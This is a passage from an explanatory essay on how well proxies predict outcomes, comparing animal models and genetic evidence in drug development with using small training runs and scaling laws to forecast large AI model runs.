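Citeline's success rates cover a ten-year window, so they change slowly and can miss a recent shift. IQVIA Institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* used only the phases that companies completed in a single year, and put the 2023 success rate at 10.8%, the highest since 2018. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that industry-wide rates in 2025 were unchanged from the year before.

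Roland also compared drug programs at small companies that used AI with programs at similar companies that did not. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programs passed Phase I, a much higher share than in the other group. They did no better in Phase II, and too few had finished Phase III to compare. Roland takes the Phase II result as a good sign, since the AI-enabled programs would have done worse there if their companies had just pushed weak drugs through Phase I.

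That reasoning is sound, but the group was small, and Roland notes that most of the programs used AI to design a molecule against a known biological target. Some of the advantage may come from choosing familiar targets. The saving would also be modest. If 75% of drugs passed Phase I and the other Citeline rates stayed the same, the likelihood of approval would rise to 10.6%, but the cost per approval would fall only from $434 million to about $395 million, because Phase I is the cheapest phase.

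Drug companies could plan around pass rates like these only because thousands of comparable drugs had gone through the same phases, with their failures recorded.

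## Why treatments that work in animals fail in patients

Sponsors usually test a drug on animals with some version of the disease before they test it on patients, yet only 28% of the drugs that enter Phase II pass it. Animal results can fail to predict patient results for two reasons. The experiment may be unreliable, so that another laboratory repeating it would get a different result. Or the experiment may be sound, but the animal's illness differs from the patient's in a way that matters. More careful experiments would solve only the first problem.

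### NXY-059, a stroke drug

Most strokes begin when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. The starved tissue produces free radicals, reactive molecules that do further damage. The drug NXY-059 traps them. Researchers tested it by blocking a brain artery in rats, mice and marmosets and measuring how much tissue died. *Evidence for the Efficacy of NXY-059 in Experimental Focal Cerebral Ischaemia*, a review that pooled the published experiments, put the average reduction in dead tissue at 43%. According to *Neuroprotection for Stroke*, the drug also met all the STAIR criteria, a checklist that academic and industry researchers wrote for judging animal evidence on stroke drugs.

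The first large trial in patients, SAINT I, seemed to confirm this. Doctors gave patients NXY-059 or a placebo within six hours of a stroke, and three months later the treated group was significantly less disabled. SAINT II then enrolled 3,306 patients, about twice as many. The drug improved neither their disability after 90 days nor their scores on a standard neurological examination, according to *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era*. *Systematic Review*, which covers stroke drugs given alongside treatments that reopen the artery, looked at patients from the two trials who had also received a clot-dissolving drug. Of those on NXY-059, 43.0% recovered well enough to live independently, compared with 42.4% of those on placebo.

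*The Role of Oxidative Stress in Acute Ischemic Stroke-Related Thrombosis* suggests that the disagreement may have arisen because more of the SAINT I patients had a poor outlook from the start. Chance is also a strong candidate, because many drugs had protected animals' brains from stroke and none had beaten a placebo in patients. Suppose that one such drug in 50 works, and that a trial passes 80% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 drugs, 16 of the 20 that work would pass, along with 49 of the 980 that don't. About three quarters of the positive trials would be wrong, so a sponsor with one positive trial would probably have a drug that didn't work.

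The animal evidence was also weaker than it looked. Only two of the nine publications on NXY-059 reported three basic safeguards:

- Chance decided which animals received the drug.
- The experimenters could not foresee which group the next animal would join.
- The person measuring the damage did not know which animals had received the drug.

Studies that didn't report these safeguards found substantially larger effects than those that did, which suggests that part of the 43% came from how researchers ran the experiments. It is less clear which safeguards matter most. *Empirical Evidence of Bias in the Design of Experimental Stroke Studies* looked at stroke drugs in general and found inflated results when the person causing the stroke knew which animals would get treatment, and when the animals were otherwise healthy. It found no significant effect of randomization or of blinded measurement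 of the outcome.

Unlike the patients, the animals were also mostly young, healthy and male. The experiments had found a benefit when treatment began up to three hours after the stroke, but the trials allowed six. SAINT II therefore shows that this drug, at this dose and with this timing, did not help these patients, but it doesn't prove that free radicals are harmless in a stroke. Later experiments by Antonic and colleagues, described in *Neuroprotection in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, also found the drug ineffective.

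Tirilazad, another drug aimed at free radicals, followed the same pattern as NXY-059. It reduced dead tissue by 29% on average in more than 18 studies with 544 animals. According to *Quest for Quality in Translational Stroke Research*, a trial with 556 patients then found no benefit, and a later review of six trials concluded that the drug had made patients worse.

### Retesting ALS drugs in mice

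Research on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that paralyzes patients by killing the nerve cells that control their muscles, shows how far unreliable experiments alone can mislead a field. Researchers had mostly tested ALS drugs on one kind of mouse, which carries about 23 copies of a faulty human gene called SOD1. At least 50 publications described treatments that made these mice live longer, but only one of those treatments, riluzole, had helped patients, and it extended their lives by perhaps two months.

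The ALS Therapy Development Institute tried to repeat some of these results (Scott, Kranz and colleagues, 2008, *Design, power, and interpretation of studies in the standard murine model*). Over five years it tested more than 70 drugs on 18,000 mice, and none significantly changed how long the mice lived.

To find out why other laboratories kept seeing benefits, the team ran a simulation with the recorded lifespans of mice that had never received a drug. A computer drew mice at random, labeled some "treated" and the rest "control", and compared the two groups' average lifespans, repeating this thousands of times. Any difference between the groups had to be due to chance.

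With four mice in each group, the averages differed by more than 5% in 58% of these sham studies. Excluding mice that had died of something other than ALS, and mice with too few copies of the gene, reduced this to 36%. Balancing the sexes and matching littermates across the two groups reduced it to 30%. With 24 carefully matched mice in each group, the false effects almost disappeared, but most published studies had used between five and ten per group.

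Of 81 published effects, 69 were small enough for noise to explain, assuming the laboratories excluded no mice. Most publications didn't report whether they had excluded any. If all the laboratories had made the proper exclusions, 24 of the 69 effects would have been too large for noise to explain.

The team then retested the best-known drugs with larger and better-matched groups:

| Drug | Mice per group, original study | Longer life, original study | Mice per group, retest | Longer life, retest |
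|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHI-P131 | 24–28 | 49% | 40 | 1.9% |
| Creatine | 12 | 19.8% | 40 | 0.7% |
| Celebrex | 12 | 19% | 90 | 0.5% |
| Minocycline | 7 | 15.8% | 48 | −0.6% |
| Ceftriaxone | 20 | 10.7% | 63 | 1.0% |
| Riluzole | 8 | 10.4% | 40 | 2.0% |

None of the retest results was statistically significant, and each retest had a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the published one. The retests did not copy every detail of the original studies. The Celebrex dose, for example, was higher than in the original study in the table. But such differences seem unlikely to have removed the benefit of every drug.

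The retests didn't settle whether the mouse was useful. Celebrex, creatine and minocycline had also failed in patients, so one could argue that properly run mouse experiments had correctly predicted those failures. But riluzole, the one drug known to help patients, showed no benefit in the mouse, although its effect may be too small for a study of that size to detect. Scott and colleagues also raised the possibility that 23 copies of the faulty SOD1 gene make the mouse so ill that no ordinary drug could slow the disease. Mutations in that gene cause only about 3% of human cases. If the mouse can't respond to a drug that would help patients, even a perfect experiment on it will produce a false stop.

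### Unreliable experiments and unsuitable models

Two drug companies also failed to confirm many published results in other fields. Begley and Ellis (2012), in *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research*, reported that scientists at the biotechnology firm Amgen tried to confirm 53 landmark papers, mostly before starting projects based on them, and succeeded with six. When they could not confirm a result, they contacted the original researchers, exchanged materials and sometimes repeated the experiment in the original laboratory. A team at the German company Bayer could confirm only about 25% of the published findings it checked well enough to continue a project. Most of those findings also concerned cancer, so the two sets of papers may overlap.

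In the papers that held up, the researchers had been careful about controls and their own bias, and had described all their data. In the other papers, the researchers often knew which samples had received the treatment when they analyzed the results, and some admitted to presenting only the experiments that supported their hypothesis. Other scientists built on the unconfirmed papers anyway, and some of these papers led to hundreds of further publications or to trials in patients.

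The Amgen figure reflects more than unreliable experiments, though. Amgen tried the findings in additional models and counted a paper as confirmed only if the result was robust enough to support a drug program. A finding that held in one line of cancer cells but not in another would have counted as a failure. Amgen also deliberately chose papers that claimed something completely new, which it expected to be riskier. Because Begley and Ellis did not name the 53 papers, outsiders could not check the count.

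Some animal experiments would give misleading results however carefully researchers repeated them and however many animals they used. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) gives several examples. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, worked in animals and in patients, but the animal studies missed a severe side effect because the virus that causes it does not occur in rodents. In cardiac arrest experiments, researchers gave animals drugs about 9.5 minutes after the heart stopped, while patients received them after about 19.4 minutes.

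### Why a weak proxy picks the wrong drugs

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a mathematical model of drug development to see whether a sponsor can make up for a weak proxy by testing many more candidates on it. Each candidate has a score on the proxy and a still unknown score for how it would perform in patients. The correlation between the two scores measures the proxy's predictive validity. It is 0 when the proxy gives no information about results in patients, and 1 when it ranks the candidates perfectly. The company tests its candidates on the proxy and continues with those that score above a threshold.

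A candidate can score well on the proxy because it is a good drug, or because it happens to suit the proxy, as when a chemical works better in mice than in people. The highest scorers tend to have both advantages. If the scores follow bell curves, as Scannell and Bosley assume, the square of the correlation gives the average share of a top candidate's score that reflects its quality in patients. At a correlation of 0.9 that share is 81%. At 0.3 it is only 9%, so the company has mostly selected drugs for traits that raise the score without helping patients.

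Testing more candidates lets the company set a higher threshold, but the candidates that clear it also have larger errors. Suppose that one candidate in 100 would work in patients. Under the model, the share of chosen candidates that work is roughly as follows:

| Correlation with patients | Company picks the best 1 in 1,000 | Company picks the best 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
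| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% |

At a correlation of 0.4, testing ten times as many candidates raises the share from 14% to 21%. Improving the correlation to 0.5 raises the share to 23% without extra testing. At a correlation of 0.2, testing ten times as many candidates hardly raises the share. Scannell and Bosley suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a 0.1 difference in correlation as experimental noise, but that a tenfold increase in testing would impress everybody.

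Weak proxies do more damage when a company uses several in a row. In one of the paper's cases, one candidate in ten would work in patients, and the company applies four tests. To pass a test, a candidate must score in the top tenth of the original group. All the tests correlate equally with one another and with the result in patients. Imagine 10,000 candidates, of which 1,000 would work:

- With a correlation of 0.9, the company screens 22 candidates for every good one it finds. It ends up with about 455 good drugs and 45 bad ones.
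- With a correlation of 0.3, it screens about 739 for every good one. It ends up with about 14 good drugs and 15 bad ones.

In the second case, more than half of the surviving drugs will fail in trials, and the company has also rejected about 986 good ones. To find as many good drugs as the first company, it would have to screen about 34 times as many candidates.

Adding another test can make the choice of drug worse. A new test that agrees closely with the old one but predicts poorly in patients repeats the old test's errors and removes some good candidates. Success in both a cell culture and a mouse is weak evidence that a drug will work in patients unless at least one of them tracks the human disease. A new test that predicts about as well as the old one but fails for different reasons is much more useful.

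Scannell and Bosley chose the correlations in these cases to show how the arithmetic works, and nobody knows the true values. Measuring them would require giving many drugs to people, including drugs that failed in animals. The paper therefore recommends trusting experienced scientists' judgment about which models predict well, even if this means screening far fewer candidates. That may be good advice, but it is hard to check without the same human testing.

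The paper also offers an explanation for the industry's long decline in productivity. The research cost of each new drug roughly doubled every nine years between 1950 and 2010, although laboratories became vastly faster at making and testing chemicals. Scannell and Bosley suggest that the best disease models fall out of use because they lead to good treatments, which leave companies with less reason to work on those diseases. Research then moves to diseases with poor models, where faster screening helps little. They present this as a hypothesis, and show only that a small fall in predictive validity could have been enough to cause the decline.

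### How often animal results carry over

Ineichen and colleagues gathered 122 reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 human diseases. To give the treatments time to progress, they looked mainly at those whose first animal experiment was more than ten years old. Half of these had reached some kind of human study, 40% a randomized trial and only 5% regulatory approval. The approval rate ranged from 0% for mental health disorders to 20% for cancer, although these groups had only 16 and 15 treatments, respectively. In the much larger group of 166 treatments for circulatory diseases, including stroke, regulators had approved 1%.

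The same paper reports 86% "concordance" between positive results in animals and in people, which seems hard to reconcile with a 5% approval rate. Part of the explanation is that the 86% compares the share of animal studies that were positive with the share of human studies that were positive, and doesn't measure how often a given treatment had the same result in both.

If eight of ten treatments work in animals and seven work in people, the ratio of human to animal successes is 7 to 8, or about 88%. But those seven could be five that worked in animals and the two that did not, so the animal result would be right for only five of the ten. Perel and colleagues compared the results for each of six treatments, and *Animal to human translation* reports that the animal and human results agreed for three. Six treatments are too few to settle the matter, but they show how much the rate of agreement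 can differ from the ratio of successes.

The early human studies may also share the weaknesses of the animal studies. Many are small and lack a proper comparison group, so both kinds of study can be wrong in the same direction. Ineichen and colleagues lean toward this explanation. In their data, 79% of animal studies, 62% of clinical studies and 50% of randomized trials were positive, so the share of positive results fell as the tests became stricter. They also cite a comparison of 37 stroke treatments, in which the benefit shrank from animals to early trials and again in Phase III.

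Their other explanation is that strict trials and regulators reject treatments that have some value. *The 5% Problem*, a 2026 review of the responses to the paper, points out that a treatment can also miss approval because of poor commercial prospects, a lack of money or manufacturing problems, none of which is evidence against the animal model. The review still argues that failures from a lack of benefit or from unexpected toxicity count against the model.

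The 5% may be too high because, as Ineichen and colleagues warn, people tend to write reviews about translation in fields where some treatments have already succeeded. It may be too low because many of the 367 treatments were not drugs that a company was trying to sell. For 31% of the treatments that reached people, the first published animal experiment came after the first clinical study, so it could not have informed the decision to start.

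A newer review, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026), covered treatments for sudden injuries tested in small rodents. Of 1,257 studies, 20% had led to human trials of the same or a related use. Among 83 drug treatments whose fate in the clinic was clear, only three were new drugs that won approval for the condition in the animal study. Another 29 had approval for something else, including minocycline, the antibiotic that failed the ALS retest. Counting these as successes would make the results look far better, but approval for another condition doesn't show whether the rodent results carried over to patients with the condition studied.

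### Human genetics as a better proxy

Some evidence about a drug's target can come from people before anyone has taken the drug. Most drugs act on a particular protein, and people are born with different versions of its gene. If those with a less active version rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks the protein may help to prevent or treat it. The best-known example is PCSK9, a protein that affects cholesterol. These genetic differences are in effect a natural experiment on the human disease, in people who have lived with the change since birth.

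In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024), Minikel, Painter and colleagues estimated that drugs whose targets had genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in development as drugs whose targets lacked it. The advantage varied between diseases and trial phases, and it grew with the researchers' confidence that they had found the right gene. The size of the gene's effect made little difference, perhaps because a drug can change a protein's activity far more than a common genetic variant does.

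Most drugs still fail even with a better proxy. If, for illustration, one in 20 drugs entering Phase I had genetic support, the overall likelihood of approval were Citeline's 6.7%, and supported drugs were 2.6 times as likely to be approved as the rest, then about 16% of supported drugs and 6% of the others would be approved. A company would need to start about six supported drugs to get one approval, compared with about 16 unsupported ones. That is a large saving, and companies can often find the genetic evidence in existing databases.

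These figures come from past drugs and may overstate the value of genetic evidence. *Human genetics as a model for target validation* notes that a successful drug can prompt scientists to study the genetics of its target, so some of the genetic support may have appeared only after the drug succeeded. The review still finds the conclusion credible, because the link also appears in studies that scan the whole genome without favoring known targets. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* adds that the studies behind these figures did not single out drug programs that had started from genetic evidence, so it is unclear how much a company would gain by choosing its targets that way.

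King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, did part of this test by checking whether genetic evidence predicted later successes. It did for diseases caused by a single gene, but there was weaker evidence that it did for common diseases with many genetic causes. All three worked at the drug company AbbVie, which had a practical interest in whether the method worked.

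Genetic evidence can suggest that a protein matters to a disease, but not whether a particular molecule will reach the protein, at what dose, or whether it will poison the liver. Animal tests can partly answer those questions. Because the two kinds of evidence go wrong for different reasons, a company learns more from using both than from running a second animal study similar to the first. Either one can guide the decision to start a trial only if the effect it measures resembles what the drug will do to the patient's disease.

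## Whether small training experiments predict large runs

AI laboratories use small models to forecast the final loss of a large run and to choose between competing designs. A small model can be good for one purpose and bad for the other. Forecasts that are all 5% too optimistic still rank the designs correctly, but forecasts accurate to within 2% may lead a laboratory to choose the worse of two designs that differ by 1%.

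### Forecasting the loss of a large run

Researchers usually write a scaling law as

L(C) = a × C^(−b) + c

Here L is the final loss, C is the compute, and a, b and c are fitted to the small runs. The loss can't fall below c, however much compute is used, because some text is unpredictable. Many researchers leave c out, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that b is about 0.05 in nearly all published fits without it. At that value, ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%.

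OpenAI used the formula, including c, to forecast GPT-4's loss. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company trained smaller models by the same methods, each with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve to their loss on its internal code. The curve closely predicted GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run started, without using its partial results, so the forecast could have helped the company decide whether to continue the run but not whether to launch it. Outsiders could not check the fit in detail because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and compute secret.

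The forecast worked partly because OpenAI had built software and training methods that behaved the same way at every model size. It did this because engineers can't tune a very large model by trial and error. A team that changes its methods as its models grow has less reason to trust such a forecast.

OpenAI also forecast how many Python problems GPT-4 would solve on the HumanEval test, using models with at most 1/1,000 of its compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. They didn't cover problems that the smaller models never solved, though laboratories build larger models largely to solve such problems. Leaving them out was reasonable, since there was no trend to extend. On another task, Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had become worse as they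 grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Forecasting this far ahead also magnifies small errors. Suppose the true value of b is 0.05 and the small runs suggest 0.055. For a run with 10,000 times as much compute, the forecast loss will be about 4.5% too low, and the laboratory would need 2.5 times as much compute to reach it. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that the fitted curve also depends on the range of compute and on which runs researchers include.

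Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, blame many bad forecasts on poorly tuned hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the model's parameters. Small models are very sensitive to these settings, and the sensitivity fades as models grow. A poorly tuned small model has a higher loss than it should, which makes the scaling curve too steep and the forecast for the large run too optimistic. Lourie and colleagues reject other researchers' conclusion that small models are useless for scaling laws, but they needed a far more extensive search for good settings than most teams run. Even then, statistical error limited how far they could extrapolate.

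### When the better design changes with size

Suppose a laboratory has to choose between design A, with a loss of C^(−0.10), and design B, with a loss of 1.15 × C^(−0.12). These exponents are larger in magnitude than the usual 0.05 to make the effect easy to see.

| Compute | Loss of A | Loss of B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.150 | 15.0% higher |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.872 | 9.8% higher |
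| 100 | 0.631 | 0.662 | 4.9% higher |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.2% higher |
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.381 | 4.3% lower |

A laboratory that tests both designs once, at 1, 10 or 100 units, will choose A. But in a run of 10,000 units, B has the lower loss, and A would need about 56% more compute to match it.

Tests at all three sizes reveal the problem, because the ratio of B's loss to A's falls by 4.5% each time compute grows tenfold. If this continues, the curves cross at about 1,084 units, where C^0.02 = 1.15. The six small runs together use 222 units, about 2% of the large run's compute.

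Extending the trend only works if the measurements are precise. If each measured gap is typically off by 1%, the error grows to about 2.2% at 10,000 units, and the laboratory will choose the wrong design about 2% of the time. If each gap is off by 2%, it will choose wrongly about 16% of the time. The method also assumes that both curves keep their shape, but a shrinking gap could level off before it closes.

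Rankings do change with size in real models. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained over 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The standard Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, improved most steadily with size, although it wasn't always the best at a given size. Performer, a variant that does less calculation on long texts, cut its prediction error by 2.7% between two sizes, while the standard Transformer cut its error by 8.4% between the same sizes.

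This table gives scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, for the standard design and two variants. The parameter counts are for the standard design, and the variants' counts are only roughly the same.

| Size | Standard Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Transformer with gated linear units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 56.9 | 57.1 | 57.0 |
| 60 million | 65.3 | 66.2 | 67.4 |
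| 223 million | 74.0 | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| 738 million | 78.3 | 77.1 | 74.3 |
| 2.9 billion | 81.5 | 78.3 | 82.9 |

The Evolved Transformer led slightly at the two smallest sizes and trailed at every larger one, so a small test would have produced a false go. Gated linear units, which let the model control how much of each signal passes through, trailed the standard design by four points at 738 million parameters but led at 2.9 billion. Their pretraining loss at 738 million was slightly lower than the standard design's, so the four-point gap probably came from the later training on specific tasks, or from chance. A laboratory that had stopped at 738 million would have dropped a design whose close relatives are now standard in Llama and many other models.

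The gap between two methods can also grow or shrink with scale without changing which one is better. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so a small test would have favored the right design but understated its advantage. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tested optimizers, the rules that turn errors into parameter changes. Some new ones were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as the usual one on models under a billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

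### Retests of published improvements

Many published improvements to the Transformer fail even in small models. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt a wide range of them in one codebase at Google and compared them in models of roughly 223 million parameters. Most gave no meaningful gain. Those that helped were mostly minor changes, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase the team was using. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct.

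Like the retests of ALS drugs in mice, this study tested whether another team could reproduce a result. It didn't test larger models. It also kept the hyperparameters fixed, which puts a design that needs different ones at a disadvantage. The team checked this by trying 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer, but most still did worse than the standard model.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with 19 newer changes and also tested the effect of model size. They trained the unmodified model three times from different random starting points. Its average score on 12 benchmarks typically varied by 0.2 percentage points, so they treated any gain below about half a point as possibly due to chance. Testing many changes adds to this risk, because even if all 19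 were useless, there would be a 62% chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% threshold. After correcting for this, they found that two changes helped and five did harm at 1.2 billion parameters.

They then trained a selection of the models at 3 billion parameters:

- All seven promising changes that finished training still beat the unmodified model, and both of the clear failures that finished still lost to it.
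- The order among the promising ones changed. Softpick, the best at the smaller size, came sixth, and a combination that had come seventh took first place.
- HybridNorm, one of the two significant gains, never finished. It broke down in all three attempts, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500.

At this modest increase in size, the small runs predicted well which changes would help and which would harm, but they ranked the helpful ones poorly and didn't reveal that HybridNorm would become unstable. Zhao and colleagues trained the unmodified model only once at the larger size, so an unlucky run could have made all seven changes look better than they were. Bad luck is unlikely to explain all of the gains, since even the smallest was 0.9 points.

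Loss was also a poor guide to how well some designs performed on benchmarks. Sigmoid Attention changes how a Transformer weighs earlier words when it predicts the next one. Its loss was only 2.4% higher than the unmodified model's, but its benchmark average was 16 points lower, so even an accurate loss forecast would not have predicted most of the drop in benchmark scores.

Some designs that failed these tests have worked in larger models. Hyper-connections, which add parallel paths between a model's layers, lowered the score at 1.2 billion parameters and broke down at 3 billion. In *mHC* (2025), a 27-billion-parameter model with hyper-connections trained unstably but still beat the standard design on all eight benchmarks, and a constrained version trained stably and scored higher on most of them. Attention Residuals, which let each layer draw selectively on earlier layers, lowered the score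 by 6 to 7 points at both sizes in the Tencent tests. The Chinese developer Moonshot used them in its large model Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

Differences in size may explain these reversals, but so may differences in how the methods were implemented and tested. Zhao and colleagues left out part of the original hyper-connections design and tested only one variant of Attention Residuals. Moonshot reports that its changes made training about 2.5 times as efficient, but this is the company's own figure for several changes combined.

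### Provoking large-run failures in small models

Some training failures normally appear only in large models, which makes them hard to catch in advance. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues reproduced two of these failures in small models by setting the learning rate very high (*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, 2023).

In one failure, the scores that a model uses to weigh earlier words grow so large that it attends to only a single word. Researchers had seen this in a vision model with 22 billion parameters and fixed it by rescaling the numbers used to compute the scores. The same fix worked in small models, and it let a model with 1.2 billion parameters train even at a learning rate of 0.3. In the other failure, the model's raw output scores drift toward very negative values late in training. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced this in a model with only 2.4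 million parameters, and a fix from large runs worked there too.

They also tracked how the attention scores grew with model size and learning rate, predicted that a larger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, and confirmed this by training that model. Engineers can therefore sometimes extrapolate a warning sign from small models to larger ones, as they do with the loss.

But they have to know which sign to watch. Wortsman and colleagues studied failures that develop slowly, and excluded sudden jumps in the loss. In the failed HybridNorm runs, the gradient, which the training program uses to update the parameters, looked the same size as in the healthy model until just before the collapse. A high learning rate also might not expose a rare software bug like the one in GPT-4.5's run.

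### Copying learning rates from small models with muP

A learning rate that works well for a small model can work badly for a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) trained simple networks with layers 256 to 8,192 units wide, and the best learning rate changed about tenfold over that range. Wide networks did very badly, or failed to train at all, at the rate that worked best for the narrowest one.

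The same learning rate changes the output of a wide layer more than that of a narrow one because of how a network adds up its units' contributions. The weights, the parameters that connect units, start out random, so many contributions cancel and their sum grows only with the square root of the width. Standard setups correct for this growth. But a training step changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes add up instead of canceling. In a simple network where each of n units has an activity of about 1, a step with learning rate r changes each output weight by about r, and the output by about r × n. The same learning rate therefore moves the output of a layer with 8,192 units 32 times as far as that of a layer with 256.

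The maximal update parametrization, or muP, removes this dependence on width. It divides the learning rate of some layers by the width and starts the output weights at smaller values. In the simple network, the output then changes by about (r / n) × n = r at any width. The best rate for a narrow model should therefore be close to the best rate for a wide one, so engineers can tune the narrow model and copy its settings to the wide one. With settings tuned on a 40-million-parameter model, the muP researchers trained a large model that outperformed the published results of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. The tuning used 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model.

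The mathematical argument covers transferring the learning rate and related settings to wider models. The evidence for transfer to deeper models, larger batches, longer texts and longer training comes only from experiments with Transformers. Settings that keep a model from memorizing its training data, such as dropout and weight decay, do not transfer. Settings tuned on one dataset or task may also fail to transfer to another.

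Wortsman and colleagues later confirmed that muP kept the best learning rate steady as models grew, but found that it didn't lower their loss or make them less sensitive to a wrong rate. muP doesn't determine which architecture is best, but it can make comparisons between architectures fairer, since a design is less likely to do worse just because its learning rate suited another model size.

### Reinforcement learning

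After pretraining, laboratories increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program scores its answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Forecasts for this stage have a much shorter record than forecasts for pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which they describe as the first large systematic study of the subject.

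They measured the share of math problems that the model solved, which can't exceed 100%, so they fitted a curve that levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the ceiling the method approaches. M is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

A method with a lower ceiling may improve faster at first and be overtaken later. Suppose two methods start at zero, with B = 1. Method X has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half of it in 2,000 GPU-hours, while method Y has a ceiling of 60% and needs 4,000 GPU-hours to reach half. After 4,000 GPU-hours, X solves 33% of the problems and Y solves 30%. They are level at 8,000, and at 16,000 Y leads by 48% to 44%. Khatri and colleagues found such reversals between real methods. Some choices mainly changed the speed of improvement, while others changed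 the ceiling. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, a seemingly minor choice, raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

The researchers tested the forecasts by training a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the rest. For a larger model, they fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and forecast up to 45,000. These forecasts extend to two to three times the compute used for fitting, compared with 10,000 times for the forecast of GPT-4's loss. They also need data from the early part of the same run, so they are more useful for deciding whether to continue a run than whether to start one.

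Very short tests may not help predict large runs at all. The researchers generally excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them made the fits less stable. Some designs became unstable only after about 4,000 GPU-hours. The study mostly used math problems, whose answers a program can check, and the curves may look different for tasks that are harder to score.

### How laboratories scale up new ideas

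Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that laboratories have long lists of ideas and try them at increasing sizes. He said that some ideas that help at small sizes do harm at larger ones, and that researchers can never be sure a trend will continue. He suggested that for every smooth scaling curve a company publishes, there are others that flattened out. OpenAI also tried its ideas for GPT-4.5 at increasing sizes.

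In *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) turned this practice into a statistical test for recommendation models. In one case, adding film genres to the input made a model worse at a small size but better at full size. The test fits a scaling law to several small runs and calculates the probability that a change will beat the existing model at full size. Across more than 40 changes, it reliably separated the helpful ones from the rest.

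The saving is limited, though, because training runs at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of full size, with the data reduced in proportion, together take about 55% of the compute of a full run. Under the rule in the first section, if one idea in five succeeds, a test that takes this much compute is worth running only if its false-go and false-stop rates add up to less than about 31%. Smaller runs would take much less compute, but the forecast would have to extrapolate further.

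Moonshot seems to have used a stricter procedure. BestHub's *Inside Kimi Linear*, a secondhand summary of a Moonshot model, describes a "Scaling Ladder" that began with about a billion active parameters and required better benchmark results at each size before moving to the next. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Moonshot introduced its new attention design in a 48-billion-parameter model in October 2025 and used a modified version in Kimi K3.

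A ladder like this protects a laboratory from false goes, because an idea has to keep working as the model grows. But it would have rejected design B in the worked example at any of the first three steps. A laboratory with many ideas may accept that loss. It could also keep a design that trails at small sizes if the gap is closing quickly enough and its measurements are precise enough to show this.

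Douglas gave another reason to keep training large models. Researchers who work only with small models may gradually adopt designs that stop improving with size, and a large run can reveal this before they build too much on those designs.

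## Drug companies that tried to stop weak projects earlier

Around 2010, more projects at large drug companies were failing in Phase II. *Phase II failures* cites data from 16 companies that together accounted for about 60% of the industry's research spending. Their Phase II pass rate fell from 28% in 2006–2007 to 18% in 2008–2009. Several companies responded by trying to stop weak drugs sooner.

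### The argument for failing early

Pink Sheet's *Pharma's R&D Fix* reported that Steven Paul, president of Lilly's research laboratories, blamed part of the problem on pipelines overloaded with Phase II drugs. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka, Dunwiddie and colleagues, 2010) proposed an approach called "quick win, fast fail". A company would spend more on tests before Phase II, so that weak drugs failed while failure was still cheap, and use the money saved on late trials to fund new candidates.

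*Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* lists the pass rates that Paul and colleagues used. About 4.1% of projects that began in the laboratory reached approval, so a company had to start about 24 projects for each approval. Of the drugs that entered human trials, 12.8% got through all three phases.

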